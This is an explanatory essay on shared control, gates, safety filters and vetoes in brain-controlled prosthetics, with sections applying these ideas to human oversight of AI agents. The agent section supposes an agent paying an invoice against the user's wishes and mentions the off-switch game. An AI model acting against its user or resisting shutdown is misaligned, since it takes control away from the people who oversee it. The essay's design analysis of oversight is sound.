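# Shared control and veto in neuroprosthetics, and their use in overseeing AI actions

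## How a brain signal becomes a movement, and where safeguards sit

A neuroprosthesis is a device that takes over a function, such as grasping, that a person has lost through injury or disease of the nervous system. Robotic arms and exoskeletons (motorized frames worn on the body) can do this when driven by a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device. Because these commands are often wrong, designers use shared control, meaning any arrangement in which a person and an automated controller both determine what the device does. Many designers also add a veto, a signal that cancels a proposed action or halts one under way.

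Overseeing AI raises a similar problem. AI models now run commands on computers and steer robots, and a person or a program has to decide which of their actions go ahead. Whether methods from prosthetics can help depends on the details of how they work, so this section follows one action, picking up a mug to drink, from the brain to the robot.

### Recording the signal

Nerve cells in the motor areas of the brain change their activity when a person moves a hand, or only imagines or attempts the movement. Paralysis often leaves that activity intact, which is why a BCI can work.

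*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways of recording brain signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap and needs no surgery. When someone imagines moving the right hand, a rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles per second weakens over the left side of the brain, and many EEG systems rely on that drop. Penetrating arrays, small grids of needles that surgeons push into the cortex, record the firing of nerve cells close to each needle. They allow much finer control, but their signal quality declines over time and most still need a cable to the outside. Electrocorticography (ECoG) grids lie on the surface of the brain and cover more area at lower fidelity. Doctors insert the Stentrode, an electrode mounted on a stent, through the blood vessels. It sits between the two halves of the brain,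 so it mostly picks up commands for the feet.

Other parts of the body can supply signals too. Electromyography (EMG) records muscle activity, but Crea, Nann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG…* that most people who need an exoskeleton have a condition that affects their muscle control and often tires them early. Eye movements tend to be preserved, and electrooculography (EOG) detects them through electrodes beside the eyes. EOG could therefore provide stop or confirm signals through an independent channel, one whose errors are unrelated to those of the main command signal.

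### From recording to motion

*An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows every stage. The user wears an EEG cap and a headset that lays graphics over a view of the real room. After the user looks at the mug for three seconds, an object-detection model identifies it, and two labels appear beside the gaze point, "Place" on the left and "Use" on the right. The user imagines pushing with the left arm to choose "Place" or pulling with the right hand to choose "Use".

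A decoder, the program that estimates the user's intended command from the recorded signal, has to tell these two apart. Each decoder must be calibrated to its user, here with 48 trials in which the participant imagined one movement or the other on cue for four seconds. The decoder splits the signal from 22 electrodes into six frequency bands, computes four numbers from each band, and feeds these 24 numbers to a classifier that outputs a probability for left and for right. Once the decoder gives the same answer three times in a row, the headset displays the chosen command as text that fills up over five seconds, and then the command goes to the robot.

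"Use the mug" doesn't specify how the arm should reach it. The arm's movements come from a learned policy, which is a program trained from data or reward to choose actions based on what it observes. Zhang and colleagues further trained an existing robot model, π0.5, on 410 demonstrations, about 90 minutes of an operator steering the arm with a gamepad. The policy uses three camera images and the arm's position to compute a short run of small changes to the hand's position, angle and grip, and it recomputes them as the scene changes. A separate safety filter keeps the arm from coming too close to the user.

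In tests with 18 healthy participants, the decoder alone was right 70% of the time on calibration data, where guessing would score 50%. In live use the figure rose to 86%, but that includes the three-in-a-row check and the participants' own corrections by gaze, so the rise doesn't reflect a better decoder. Reading the person was less reliable than moving the arm, which failed only twice, both times while putting the mug away.

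Implants allow a different kind of command. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, worked with two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) who had penetrating arrays. Their software counted voltage spikes on each electrode every 20 or 30 milliseconds and smoothed the counts into a firing rate. During calibration it fitted, for each electrode, the equation

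$$\sqrt{r} = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} b_i v_i$$

where *r* is that electrode's firing rate, $b_0$ is a constant, and the sum runs over four velocities: the hand's movement in three directions and the speed at which it opens or closes. Each $b_i$ measures how strongly the electrode responds to the velocity it multiplies. Working backwards from all the firing rates together gives an estimate of the velocity the user wants. So the user steers the arm continuously, tens of times per second, where a participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues makes one choice and waits.

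### Why decoders make mistakes

The skull and the fluid around the brain blur and weaken the brain's signal before it reaches the scalp (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*). Sensors there also pick up artifacts, which are electrical activity from other sources such as muscles, blinks and nearby equipment. Fatigue, attention and mood change the signal as well. Results also vary widely between people. In the augmented-reality study, accuracy after calibration ranged from 60% for some participants to 94% for others.

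Implants record from inside the skull, but their signals still drift, meaning that the relationship between recorded activity and what the user intends gradually changes. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, using 73 sessions over five years in which one man moved a computer cursor. Average firing rates can shift within minutes. Electrodes also move slightly, devices degrade, and cells change. The team trained a decoder on one session and applied it to later ones. After one to two weeks, the decoder's median constant error was 79% as large as the user's strongest push, like a joystick that always pulls to one side. Wilson and colleagues judge this enough to make control almost impossible. Software can subtract a constant error fairly easily, but it is harder to correct the other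 change they found, in which cells come to respond to different directions of movement than before.

Drift is worse in some cases than in others. In *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*, a participant with surface electrodes controlled six joints using the same decoder in two sessions two months apart. Another man with surface electrodes kept control of a robotic arm for seven months, according to UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface*. The article describes this as working without adjustment, but also mentions a 15-minute "tune-up". Drift can also be detected. In *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, a measure computed from brain activity alone correlated with the decline in two users' cursor control (0.93 and 0.72), so a program could flag an outdated decoder without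 knowing what the user meant to do.

The harm an error does depends on the kind of command. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *NI-ACT*, using monkey brain recordings and a simulated arm. If the decoder estimates velocity continuously, one bad estimate bends only part of the path, and the user can steer back. But if a learned policy receives the goal once and then acts alone, a wrong goal persists for the entire action, so the arm can move smoothly and still grasp the wrong object.

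### False activations, missed activations and user authority

Besides choosing the wrong action, a decoder can cause a false activation, in which the device acts although the user intended no action. For example, the robotic hand might close while the user is chatting with a visitor. The decoder can also cause a missed activation, in which the user imagines the pull but the mug stays on the table. Making a decoder more cautious generally reduces false activations but increases missed ones.

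The chat with the visitor is an example of the no-control state, when the user is not trying to command the device. Bashashati, Ward and Birch (2007), in *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface*, describe users in this state as idle, daydreaming, or "thinking about a problem or lunch". Users of a device meant to stay on all day are in this state most of the time, but many BCIs handle it badly. Some of the fastest BCI spellers, which let people type by looking at flickering targets, cannot recognize it. *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* reports that they give random output when the user pauses to think.

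The decoder in the mug example has the same gap, since it can only output left or right. Requiring three matching outputs does not help much, because a tossed coin lands the same way three times in a row after seven tosses on average. A daydreaming user's main protection there is the three-second gaze at an object.

These errors are hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what a user intended. *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments* describes the two usual workarounds: the experimenter tells the user when to act, or the user reports whether each action was correct. Neither closely resembles everyday use at home.

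User authority is the user's power to set the goal, start the action and override the automation. Someone who picks the mug over the spoon, decides when to drink and can cancel the action has a good deal of authority, even if software plans the path. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as treating the human as the team's leader and connects it to the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who caused an action. However, a user might be able to override the robot at every stage and still feel that the robot caused the action.

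### Four places for a safeguard

The earliest place for a safeguard is before the main decoder runs. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a BCI that decodes imagined speech only after the user unlocks it by imagining a keyword. In a test with one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time. A prosthetic arm could use the same lock. A detector still has to run all day to catch the keyword, so the lock makes the detection problem easier but doesn't remove it.

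A gate is a check between decoding and motion that an action must pass before the device carries it out. The three-in-a-row rule is one gate. Another is dwell, which requires a signal to stay above a threshold for a set time. Designers can pair dwell with hysteresis, where the switch resets only once the signal falls below a second, lower threshold, so that a signal hovering near the first threshold does not repeatedly turn the device on and off. Gates add delay. Three seconds of gaze and five seconds of filling text delay the mug's movement by at least eight seconds. Gates also may not let the user cancel at every stage. Looking away before the decoder settles cancels the selection, but looking away during the last five seconds sends the *opposite* command, so a user who no longer wants to drink makes the robot put the mug away.

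Automation can correct the device's motion as it happens. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much weight the person and the automation each get at a given moment. Blending is a form of arbitration that combines their commands into one, usually as a weighted average. In the system that Downey and colleagues tested, the user has full control of the arm's path until the hand enters a cone-shaped zone around an object. Inside the cone, a camera-guided controller gains weight as the hand nears a good grasping position. The user must still command the hand to close, and can take back full control by steering out of the cone.

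The last safeguard is a veto after motion has started. Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, tested an exoskeleton that closes the wearer's hand during imagined grasping and reopens it when the wearer looks fully to the left or right. Closing takes five seconds, which leaves time to react. In the drinking task that Crea and colleagues ran, participants took about 1.5 seconds on average to start a movement with their eyes, and stopping one the same way would presumably take about as long. The EEG decoder in that study had a false alarm rate of 17%, and Crea and colleagues conclude that any brain-controlled device will need a veto.

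Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017), writing in *Science*, propose a veto for every semi-autonomous system. They add that a user who fails to use it could be legally liable for an injury, much like a driver who fails to brake. That seems fair only if the veto is reliable and the user had time to use it.

### AI agents and the reversal of roles

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the examples of fetching information from a website and clicking a button for the user. Agents can also write and run code and manage files. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that because agents act with less human oversight, they have more room to misread what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026),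 which analyzed millions of interactions, found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for increasingly long periods.

In a prosthesis, the person proposes the action, but the decoded command is noisy, so automation is often the safeguard. It filters out stray commands and steadies the hand near the mug. With an AI agent, the machine instead proposes the action, and the person is often the safeguard. An agent's request to delete a folder is clear text, and the doubt is about whether deleting the folder is a good idea.

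A prosthesis with a learned policy contains both arrangements. Until the command "Use" goes through, software checks the human's noisy input. For about the next 18 seconds, the policy chooses every movement as the mug travels towards the user's face. The gaze controls that Zhang and colleagues describe all act before the command goes through, so only the safety filter and a 40-second timeout remain to catch the policy's mistakes.

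## Formal models of dividing control between user and machine

In the mug example, control passes from the user to the policy all at once. Most shared control is less abrupt, and roboticists have proposed several formal rules for it. The simplest is to average the user's command with the machine's. Under other rules, the machine chooses an action that suits every goal the user might have, replaces a bad command with the closest acceptable one, or intervenes only to prevent a collision. Researchers mostly tested these rules with joysticks, keyboards or body tracking, which give much cleaner signals than a brain decoder.

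### Averaging the two commands

Teleoperation means steering a robot from a distance. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe assistance with it as a weighted average, also known as linear blending:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,r$$

In the formula *a* = (1 − α)*u* + α*r*, *u* is the user's command, *r* is the command the robot would choose by itself, and *a* is what the robot does. The weight α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full autonomy). For example, when α is 0.3, if the user pushes the hand left at 10 cm per second and the robot would move it forward at 10 cm per second, the hand moves left at 7 cm per second and forward at 3. Many older methods fit the same formula. When a robot takes over near the object, α jumps to 1 at some distance, while in the cone-shaped zone that Downey and colleagues used, α rises gradually.

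To compute *r*, the robot needs a guess about what the user is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the route so far with the best possible route to each object:

$$P(G \mid \text{route so far}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\left(C_{\text{direct}} - C_{\text{so far}} - C_{\text{remaining}}\right)$$

*P(G)* is the probability of goal *G* before the user moved, and each *C* is the cost of a stretch of movement. Suppose cost is distance, and the hand has moved 3 units to the right. A cup lies 4 units further on in the same direction, so the user has made no detour. A bottle lies 4 units from the hand, at a right angle to its movement. The straight path from the start to the bottle is 5 units, but the path through the hand's current position is 7, so the detour is 2. If both objects were equally likely at the start, the cup now has a probability of 88%.

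The formula guesses the target less accurately for some users than for others. Dragan and Srinivasa saw that some users head straight for an object while others move along one direction at a time, which the formula counts as a detour. The robot could learn each user's habits from examples, but strong assistance distorts the examples, because the recorded path then includes the user's struggle against a wrong guess.

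Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how good the prediction is, which then has to be measured. In their experiment in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, confidence was $\max(0,\,1-d/D)$, where *d* is the distance from the user's position to the robot's target and *D* is a cutoff. This formula measures closeness, so it can give high confidence to the wrong target when the user's hand passes it on the way to the right one.

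In the experiment, eight students used their own arm movements to steer a robot toward the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the robot aimed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one. A "timid" mode capped α below 1, while an "aggressive" mode took over once confidence passed a minimum. Tasks took about 30 seconds longer when the robot's aim was wrong, and the timid mode worked significantly better in those tasks. Everyone preferred the aggressive mode on hard tasks when the robot was right. The aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower overall, but the experimenters made the robot wrong half the time, so that figure is a poor guide to a robot that is usually right. After seeing the aggressive mode fail, participants said they no longer trusted it and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right.

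In a later, fuller account, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that the weight, α, should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is. The formula is simple, but nearly all the difficulty is in choosing α.

### Two safe paths and an obstacle

No choice of α fixes the next problem. Picture a powered wheelchair heading for a pillar. The chair hits the pillar if its center passes within 0.5 meters of the pillar's center. The user steers to pass 0.8 meters to the left, and the robot plans to pass 0.8 meters to the right. Both paths are safe. Counting left as negative, the blended path crosses at

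$$y = (1-\alpha)(-0.8) + \alpha(0.8) = 0.8\,(2\alpha - 1)$$

With equal weights, *y* is 0 and the chair hits the pillar, as it does for every α between about 0.19 and 0.81. Below that range the user drives almost alone, and above it the robot overrules the user's safe choice.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, uses cases like this to criticize linear blending. Trautman proves that linear blending gives the best balance of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user if the user and the robot each have only one plausible path. It generally does not when either has several. The planner selects the path it rates highest before taking the user's command into account, so it never considers a good second path on the user's side of the pillar.

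Trautman's alternative keeps all the plausible paths and picks the most probable combination. Each pair of a user path *h* and a robot path *f* gets the score

$$P(h)\;P(f)\;\exp\left(-\frac{(h-f)^2}{2\gamma}\right)$$

where the last factor rewards agreement, and γ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. Say the robot gives its right-hand path a probability of 0.6 and its left-hand path 0.4, the user is clearly going left, and γ is 0.5. The left path scores 0.40. The right path scores 0.6 × 0.077, or about 0.05, so the chair goes left with the user.

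Trautman argues that this removes the need for hand-picked weights, which seems overstated because someone still has to pick γ. In the example, any γ above about 3.2 sends the chair to the right. The chair still gets past the pillar, whereas with the average it does not.

Another objection to Dragan and Srinivasa's scheme is that it uses the user's command twice, first to predict the goal and again in the average. With a brain decoder, one misread command would both push the arm the wrong way and shift the robot's prediction of the goal.

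One reply to the critique is that controllers recompute the blend many times a second. If the chair drifts left, the planner may switch to the left path too, and a user who sees the pillar coming can steer harder. But with balanced weights the chair doesn't drift, and a user whose commands are slow or noisy may not correct its course in time.

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) discusses another option, a collision guard that ignores unsafe commands from the user. This guard would never trigger in the pillar example, because the user's command is safe. It would have to check the blended command instead.

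Other systems change how much control the person has during a task. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained an arbitration rule that gives the person more authority at decision points, such as a fork around an obstacle. Their system detects a fork by checking whether the robot's possible directions form more than one cluster. In Liang, Tian and colleagues' *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot takes full control of one pair of arms when the estimate of an operator's stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness stays high for a full second. It provides no help if it finds no feasible path. Because this system doesn't average the operator's and robot's commands, it can't blend two paths into a collision, but the operator cannot steer those arms until the robot finishes or someone stops it.

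Trautman's 2015 paper contains no experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that other researchers have since applied the framework to wheelchair navigation, and that blending methods still often start from the linear formula. Trautman's own theorem supports these blending methods when one goal is obvious and there is one sensible way to reach it, as in the last few centimeters before a grasp.

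### Acting before the goal is known

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) presents a method that lets a robot help with all the user's possible goals at once, instead of giving no help until it is confident about one. The method treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when some relevant fact is hidden, in this case the user's goal.

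The robot starts with a probability for each goal *g* in a fixed list and updates it from the user's inputs:

$$b(g) = \frac{p(g)\,\prod_t \pi(u_t \mid x_t, g)}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\,\prod_t \pi(u_t \mid x_t, g')}$$

The term $\pi(u_t \mid x_t, g)$ is the probability that a user who wants *g* would give input $u_t$ when the robot is at $x_t$. Suppose a canteen, a block and a cup are equally likely to be the goal at first, and the probability of a push to the left is 0.6 if the user wants the canteen, 0.3 if the block and 0.1 if the cup. After one push to the left, the goals have those same probabilities. After a second push with the same likelihoods, the probabilities are about 0.78 for the canteen, 0.20 for the block and 0.02 for the cup.

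Javdani and colleagues infer the user's goal from the user's inputs alone, not from the robot's own movements. Otherwise the robot would drift toward one possible goal, such as a canteen, count that drift as evidence that the user wants the canteen, and assign that goal an ever higher probability.

The robot then scores each possible action *a* by its expected cost:

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

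$Q_g$ is the cost of taking action *a* now and then finishing the task as well as possible for goal *g*. The cost also includes a penalty, $(a-u)^2$, for departing from the user's command. The robot moves in the direction that lowers the total. Solving the full POMDP would take far too much computation, so this method, called hindsight optimization, plans as if the true goal will become known right after the current step. The robot therefore never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider that an advantage, since people get annoyed when a machine keeps questioning them.

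If two objects stand ahead of the hand, one slightly left and one slightly right, moving forward helps with both, so the robot moves forward even when each is equally likely to be the user's goal. A system that has to pick one goal first would not help there. Because the method averages costs and not commands, it can also avoid the pillar, since a collision on the middle path has a high cost whatever the user's goal. That only works if the costs include collisions, and the simple distance-based costs in Javdani and colleagues' experiment did not.

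Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up three objects with a robot arm, trying both hindsight optimization and a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimization. Yet they leaned toward blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred hindsight optimization), though with so few people this was not statistically significant. They also felt more in control with blending. One participant who got faster with hindsight optimization still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

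The recorded movements suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it toward the right object, while people who preferred blending were often pushing against the robot. Both groups were responding to the assistance, but the model assumes that users give the same input they would give without it. A user who stops pushing because the robot is already going the right way therefore provides less evidence than the model predicts, and one who pushes back hard provides a different kind of evidence.

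### Taking the nearest acceptable action

Both methods so far need a list of goals. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an assistant, called a copilot, that doesn't. The copilot learns by trial and error to estimate *Q(s,a)*, the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The situation includes which keys the user is pressing. The copilot isn't told the goal, but in training it receives a large reward when the user's task succeeds, so it learns which key presses go with which goals.

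The copilot does not simply take the action with the highest value. People steer by watching what their commands do, and a machine that keeps ignoring them makes their commands worse. So the rule keeps every action whose value is high enough and takes the one most similar to the user's:

$$a = \underset{a'\,:\;Q'(s,a')\,\ge\,(1-\tau)\,Q'(s,a^*)}{\arg\max}\; f(a',u)$$

$Q'$ is the value of an action above that of the worst available one, $a^*$ is the best action, and *f* measures similarity to the user's choice *u*. The tolerance τ runs from 0, where only the best action will do, to 1, where the user always gets their way. (Reddy and colleagues call it α, but it runs in the opposite direction from the α in linear blending.)

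Their first test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the game's six actions combines a steering command (left, right or off) with the main engine on or off. Suppose the user steers left with the engine off, which scores 3 above the worst action, while the best action, right with the engine on, scores 10 above it. With τ at 0.6, the cutoff is 4. If left with the engine on scores 6 and the other three actions fall below the cutoff, the copilot keeps the user's steering and turns on the engine.

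Twelve people played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, with τ at 0.6. All of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot's help. The person and copilot together succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often. This may be because a copilot that doesn't know where to land can avoid many crashes by not landing. In simulations with artificial players, the copilot alone reached the landing site in only 3% of rounds and crashed in 16%, so most of the time it did neither.

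In a second test, four people flew a real quadrotor drone, which had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object that only the user knew. The results were similar, but Reddy and colleagues call them mainly anecdotal because the group was small. They are even weaker as evidence for the rule, because the team set τ to 1 whenever the user pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. By the formula, the drone obeyed every key press exactly, and the copilot flew whenever the user let go. Control switched between the two without any search for the nearest acceptable action, which only the video game tested.

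The best tolerance τ also depends on the user. In simulation, a player who was slow or made occasional mistakes did best with τ around 0.5, while one who only pointed toward the landing site and ignored gravity did best with τ at 0, which gave the copilot full control.

### Intervening only at a limit

A safety filter starts from the user's command and changes it only if it would break a constraint. In its usual form the rule is

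$$a = \underset{a' \in S(x)}{\arg\min}\; \lVert a' - u \rVert^2$$

where *S(x)* is the set of commands that are safe in situation *x*. If the user's command is in the set, it goes through unchanged. If not, the device carries out the closest command that is. The wheelchair user who steers left of the pillar therefore goes left. The filter doesn't need to know where the user is going, and it has no opinion on whether the route is a good one, which makes it the most respectful of user authority among these rules.

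Reddy and colleagues took their idea of staying close to the user from a driving version of this approach, called parallel autonomy. They point out that it needs an explicit description of the surroundings, including the road's edges and how other cars will behave. It also has to look far enough ahead for the car to stop in time. A car moving at 10 meters per second that can slow down by 5 meters per second every second needs 10 meters to stop. A filter that checks for collisions only in the next tenth of a second won't intervene until the car is a meter from a wall.

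Trautman describes two cases of overriding a user's command, the first helpful and the second not. In the first, a driver who has been texting looks up, panics and jerks the wheel, although the car is driving safely. A guard that ignores the unsafe command prevents a crash. In the second, a robot faces a crowd waiting for an elevator. Its operator hears that the elevator is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The same guard overrides the operator, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd.

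Trautman claims that a system can handle both cases by considering several possible paths at once. In the elevator case, the system would keep an unlikely path through the crowd as an option, and the operator's command would make it likely enough to follow. This works only if the robot had already given that path some probability. It also means that a confident operator who is wrong about the elevator could lead the robot into people. Both cases are thought experiments, so they don't show how often a real operator knows better than the guard.

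### Actions with no average

Many of the choices an AI agent faces have no useful midpoint. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a $1,000 invoice and the user wants to hold the payment. Averaging the amounts gives $500, which sends money the user wanted to keep and doesn't settle the invoice. If they disagree about whom to pay, there is no recipient halfway between two companies. If the options are numbered so that 1 means "pay", 2 means "delete the invoice" and 3 means "hold", the average of paying and holding is deleting, only because of the order of the list. The designer could blend probabilities instead, but an α of 0.5 would then give the agent an even chance of paying the invoice against the user's wishes.

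The rule that Reddy and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it needs only a value for each action and a measure of similarity between actions. Both their tasks used separate actions, 6 in the game and 18 for the drone. The similarity measure needs some care, though, because theirs counts how many parts of two actions match. With payments, sending the right amount to the wrong person would count as exactly as close to the intended payment as sending the wrong amount to the right person.

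Safety filters apply even more directly to AI agents. The formula still works with the roles reversed, so that the agent proposes an action and a person sets the limits. For example, a filter could stop any payment above a limit or to a new recipient. If the only choices are to send or not to send, the nearest safe alternative to sending is not sending, so the filter becomes a gate. When an action can't be undone, blocking it is probably better than substituting a similar one, since the substitute, such as a smaller payment, may be something neither the user nor the agent proposed.

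Expected cost still applies here, since it can be calculated for each available action and the action with the lowest value chosen. Javdani and colleagues mention work by Fern and Tadepalli on an assistant that suggests actions for a user to accept or reject, which is close to how many people use AI agents. Even in that simple setting, finding the best suggestion is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A simple strategy based only on immediate benefit still has a guaranteed limit on how much worse it does than the best one. The off-switch game is a related model of when a machine should let a person shut it down.

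### When the goals, values or limits are wrong

All of these results depend on something the designer supplies, such as the list of goals. If the user wants a spoon that is not on the list, the belief update still divides 100% among the canteen, the block and the cup. If the user's movements have probabilities of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 under those three goals, the formula turns these into 50%, 25% and 25%, and the robot starts helping with the canteen. A designer can add a check on the raw probabilities and give the user full control when no goal explains the movements well. Learning intentions from data does not remove the problem, because Farhadi and colleagues note that such methods have difficulty handling intentions absent from their training data.

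Value estimates can be wrong in less obvious ways. Reddy and colleagues rewarded their copilot for flying slowly and level, reasoning that speed and tilt are dangerous for anyone. Players complained that it stabilized the craft too much and slowed the descent. The cutoff is also relative to the best and worst actions available, so at least one action always passes, even when every option is terrible. An agent that uses this rule for payments would need "do nothing" as a possible action, with a sensible value assigned to it.

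Testing can uncover some of these failures. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a search for situations where shared control performs worst, using hindsight optimization as an example. The search covers only the kinds of situation and user that its designers thought to simulate, but it is more informative than an average over easy cases.

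These models work badly when the user isn't trying to do anything, even if every estimate in them is right. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user gives input all the time, and when there is none, their robot moves by itself to the position with the lowest expected cost. Reddy and colleagues' copilot takes over completely when the user presses nothing. A safety filter would allow a robotic hand to close on empty air, since that breaks no limit. Letting go of the keys in a game may well be a request for help, but for someone with a prosthetic arm who is chatting with a visitor, any of these movements would be a false activation.

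## Tests on recorded signals of how often a device acts unasked

Researchers can measure how often a decoder causes false activations without building a robot. They record people who alternate between resting and performing or imagining an action, run the decoder on the recording, and count how often it detects an action during rest and how often it misses a real one. These tests cost little and let researchers compare several decoders on the same signals. But researchers usually report the results as percentages of the decoder's decisions, and if the decoder makes many decisions per second, even a small percentage can mean that the device moves almost constantly when the user is at rest.

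### Why a 1% error rate can be unusable

Bashashati and colleagues started from an earlier brain switch that uses EEG to detect one movement, a bend of the right index finger. At their setting, its false positive rate was 1%, meaning that 1% of its decisions during rest wrongly reported a movement. Their own designs make 16 decisions a second. In general,

$$\text{false activations per hour} = 3600 \times f \times p$$

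where *f* is the number of decisions per second and *p* is the false positive rate. With 16 decisions a second and a rate of 1%, the device acts unasked 576 times an hour, or about once every six seconds. Bashashati and colleagues consider this unsuitable for real use. To get down to one false activation an hour, the rate would have to be about 0.0017%.

At the 1% setting, the earlier switch also detected only 41% of intended movements. Allowing a false positive rate of 5% raised detection to almost 100%, but at 16 decisions a second that means a false activation every 1.25 seconds. This trade-off applies to every remedy below, so you learn little from a low false activation rate without knowing how many real commands the device detected.

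Bashashati and colleagues' new design used a larger movement, extending the whole hand, which they expected to leave a clearer trace in the EEG. One detector detects whether there was a movement, and a second identifies which hand moved. In recordings from four able-bodied people, the first detector found 58% of movements at a 1% false positive rate, and the full design found the movement and identified the correct hand 40% of the time. The scoring was fairly generous, because a movement counted as detected if the switch fired at least once between a quarter of a second before it and half a second after. About 12 decisions fit into that window, so a switch that fired at random 1% of the time would detect about 11% of movements.

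### Teaching the decoder what rest looks like

The most obvious remedy is to include rest in the training data, so that "no command" is one of the decoder's possible outputs. *A Co-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interface for End Users with Severe Motor Impairment* (Faller, Scherer and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 22 people, 20 of whom had never used this kind of BCI. The program collected examples of imagined left-hand movement, imagined right-hand movement and relaxing with eyes open. It then kept whichever imagined movement was easier to distinguish from relaxing, and recalibrated as more data came in. Within 24 minutes of training, it separated imagined movement from rest better than chance for 18 of the 22 people.

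In the next, harder test, an arrow rotated past a ring of menu items. Users had to imagine the movement when the arrow pointed at the target and do nothing the rest of the time. Only 11 of 20 did better than chance, with an average accuracy of 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

A decoder that rarely fires during one kind of rest may fire often during another. In *Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface*, Fatourechi, Ward and Birch (2008) collected their examples of rest while four participants counted how often a ball bounced off the edge of a screen. For one participant, the decoder's false positive rate stayed below 0.1% in a later ball-counting session, but the same decoder fired repeatedly in the pauses between that person's finger movements. Fatourechi and colleagues think this happened because the training data contained no such pauses.

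Sleep is a more extreme case. In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) worked with a woman almost completely paralyzed by the disease. Her implant produced mouse clicks when she attempted to tap her fingers, and by day it worked very accurately. The team ran the daytime decoder on 86 hours of recordings from nights when she wasn't using the BCI, and it produced 245 clicks an hour. Her brain signals were stronger and more variable at night, a difference that daytime testing would not have revealed.

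### Smoothing, debounce, dwell and cool-down

Designers can also leave the decoder as it is and process its output. Smoothing replaces each reading with a running average. Suppose the average gives the newest reading a weight of 0.2 and the previous average a weight of 0.8, and the device acts above 0.5. A single stray reading of 1 among zeros lifts the average to only 0.2, so the device doesn't act. If the readings stay at 1, the average reaches 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and then 0.59, so the device acts on a real command after a short delay, at the fourth reading.

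Debounce comes from mechanical switches, whose contacts can bounce and register one press as several. After the decoder detects a command, software forces the output back to "no command" for a moment, so that a burst of false detections counts as one. Fatourechi and colleagues tested different blocking times on their recordings. For three of the four participants, blocking one decision, or an eighth of a second, gave the best ratio of correct to false detections. With longer blocks, a false activation can make the software miss a real command that comes right after it.

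A cool-down, or refractory period, extends the block to several seconds. In *Self-Paced Online vs. Cue-Based Offline Brain–Computer Interfaces for Inducing Neural Plasticity*, for example, the system switched off for five seconds after each detection. If a switch fires falsely every 6.25 seconds on average, a five-second cool-down would lengthen the average gap to 11.25 seconds. That would cut false activations from 576 an hour to 320, but the switch would be unable to respond to real commands 44% of the time. A cool-down reduces repeated false activations but does not prevent the first, which can be enough to knock over a mug.

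Dwell can prevent that first unwanted movement, because the signal has to last before the device moves at all. It would be extremely effective if the decoder's errors were independent. With a 1% chance of error per decision, three wrong decisions in a row would then happen one time in a million. Real errors are far from independent, because many decoders analyze the last two seconds of signal and update several times a second. If a new two-second window starts every quarter of a second, neighboring windows share 87.5% of their data, so whatever caused an error in one window will probably cause another in the next.

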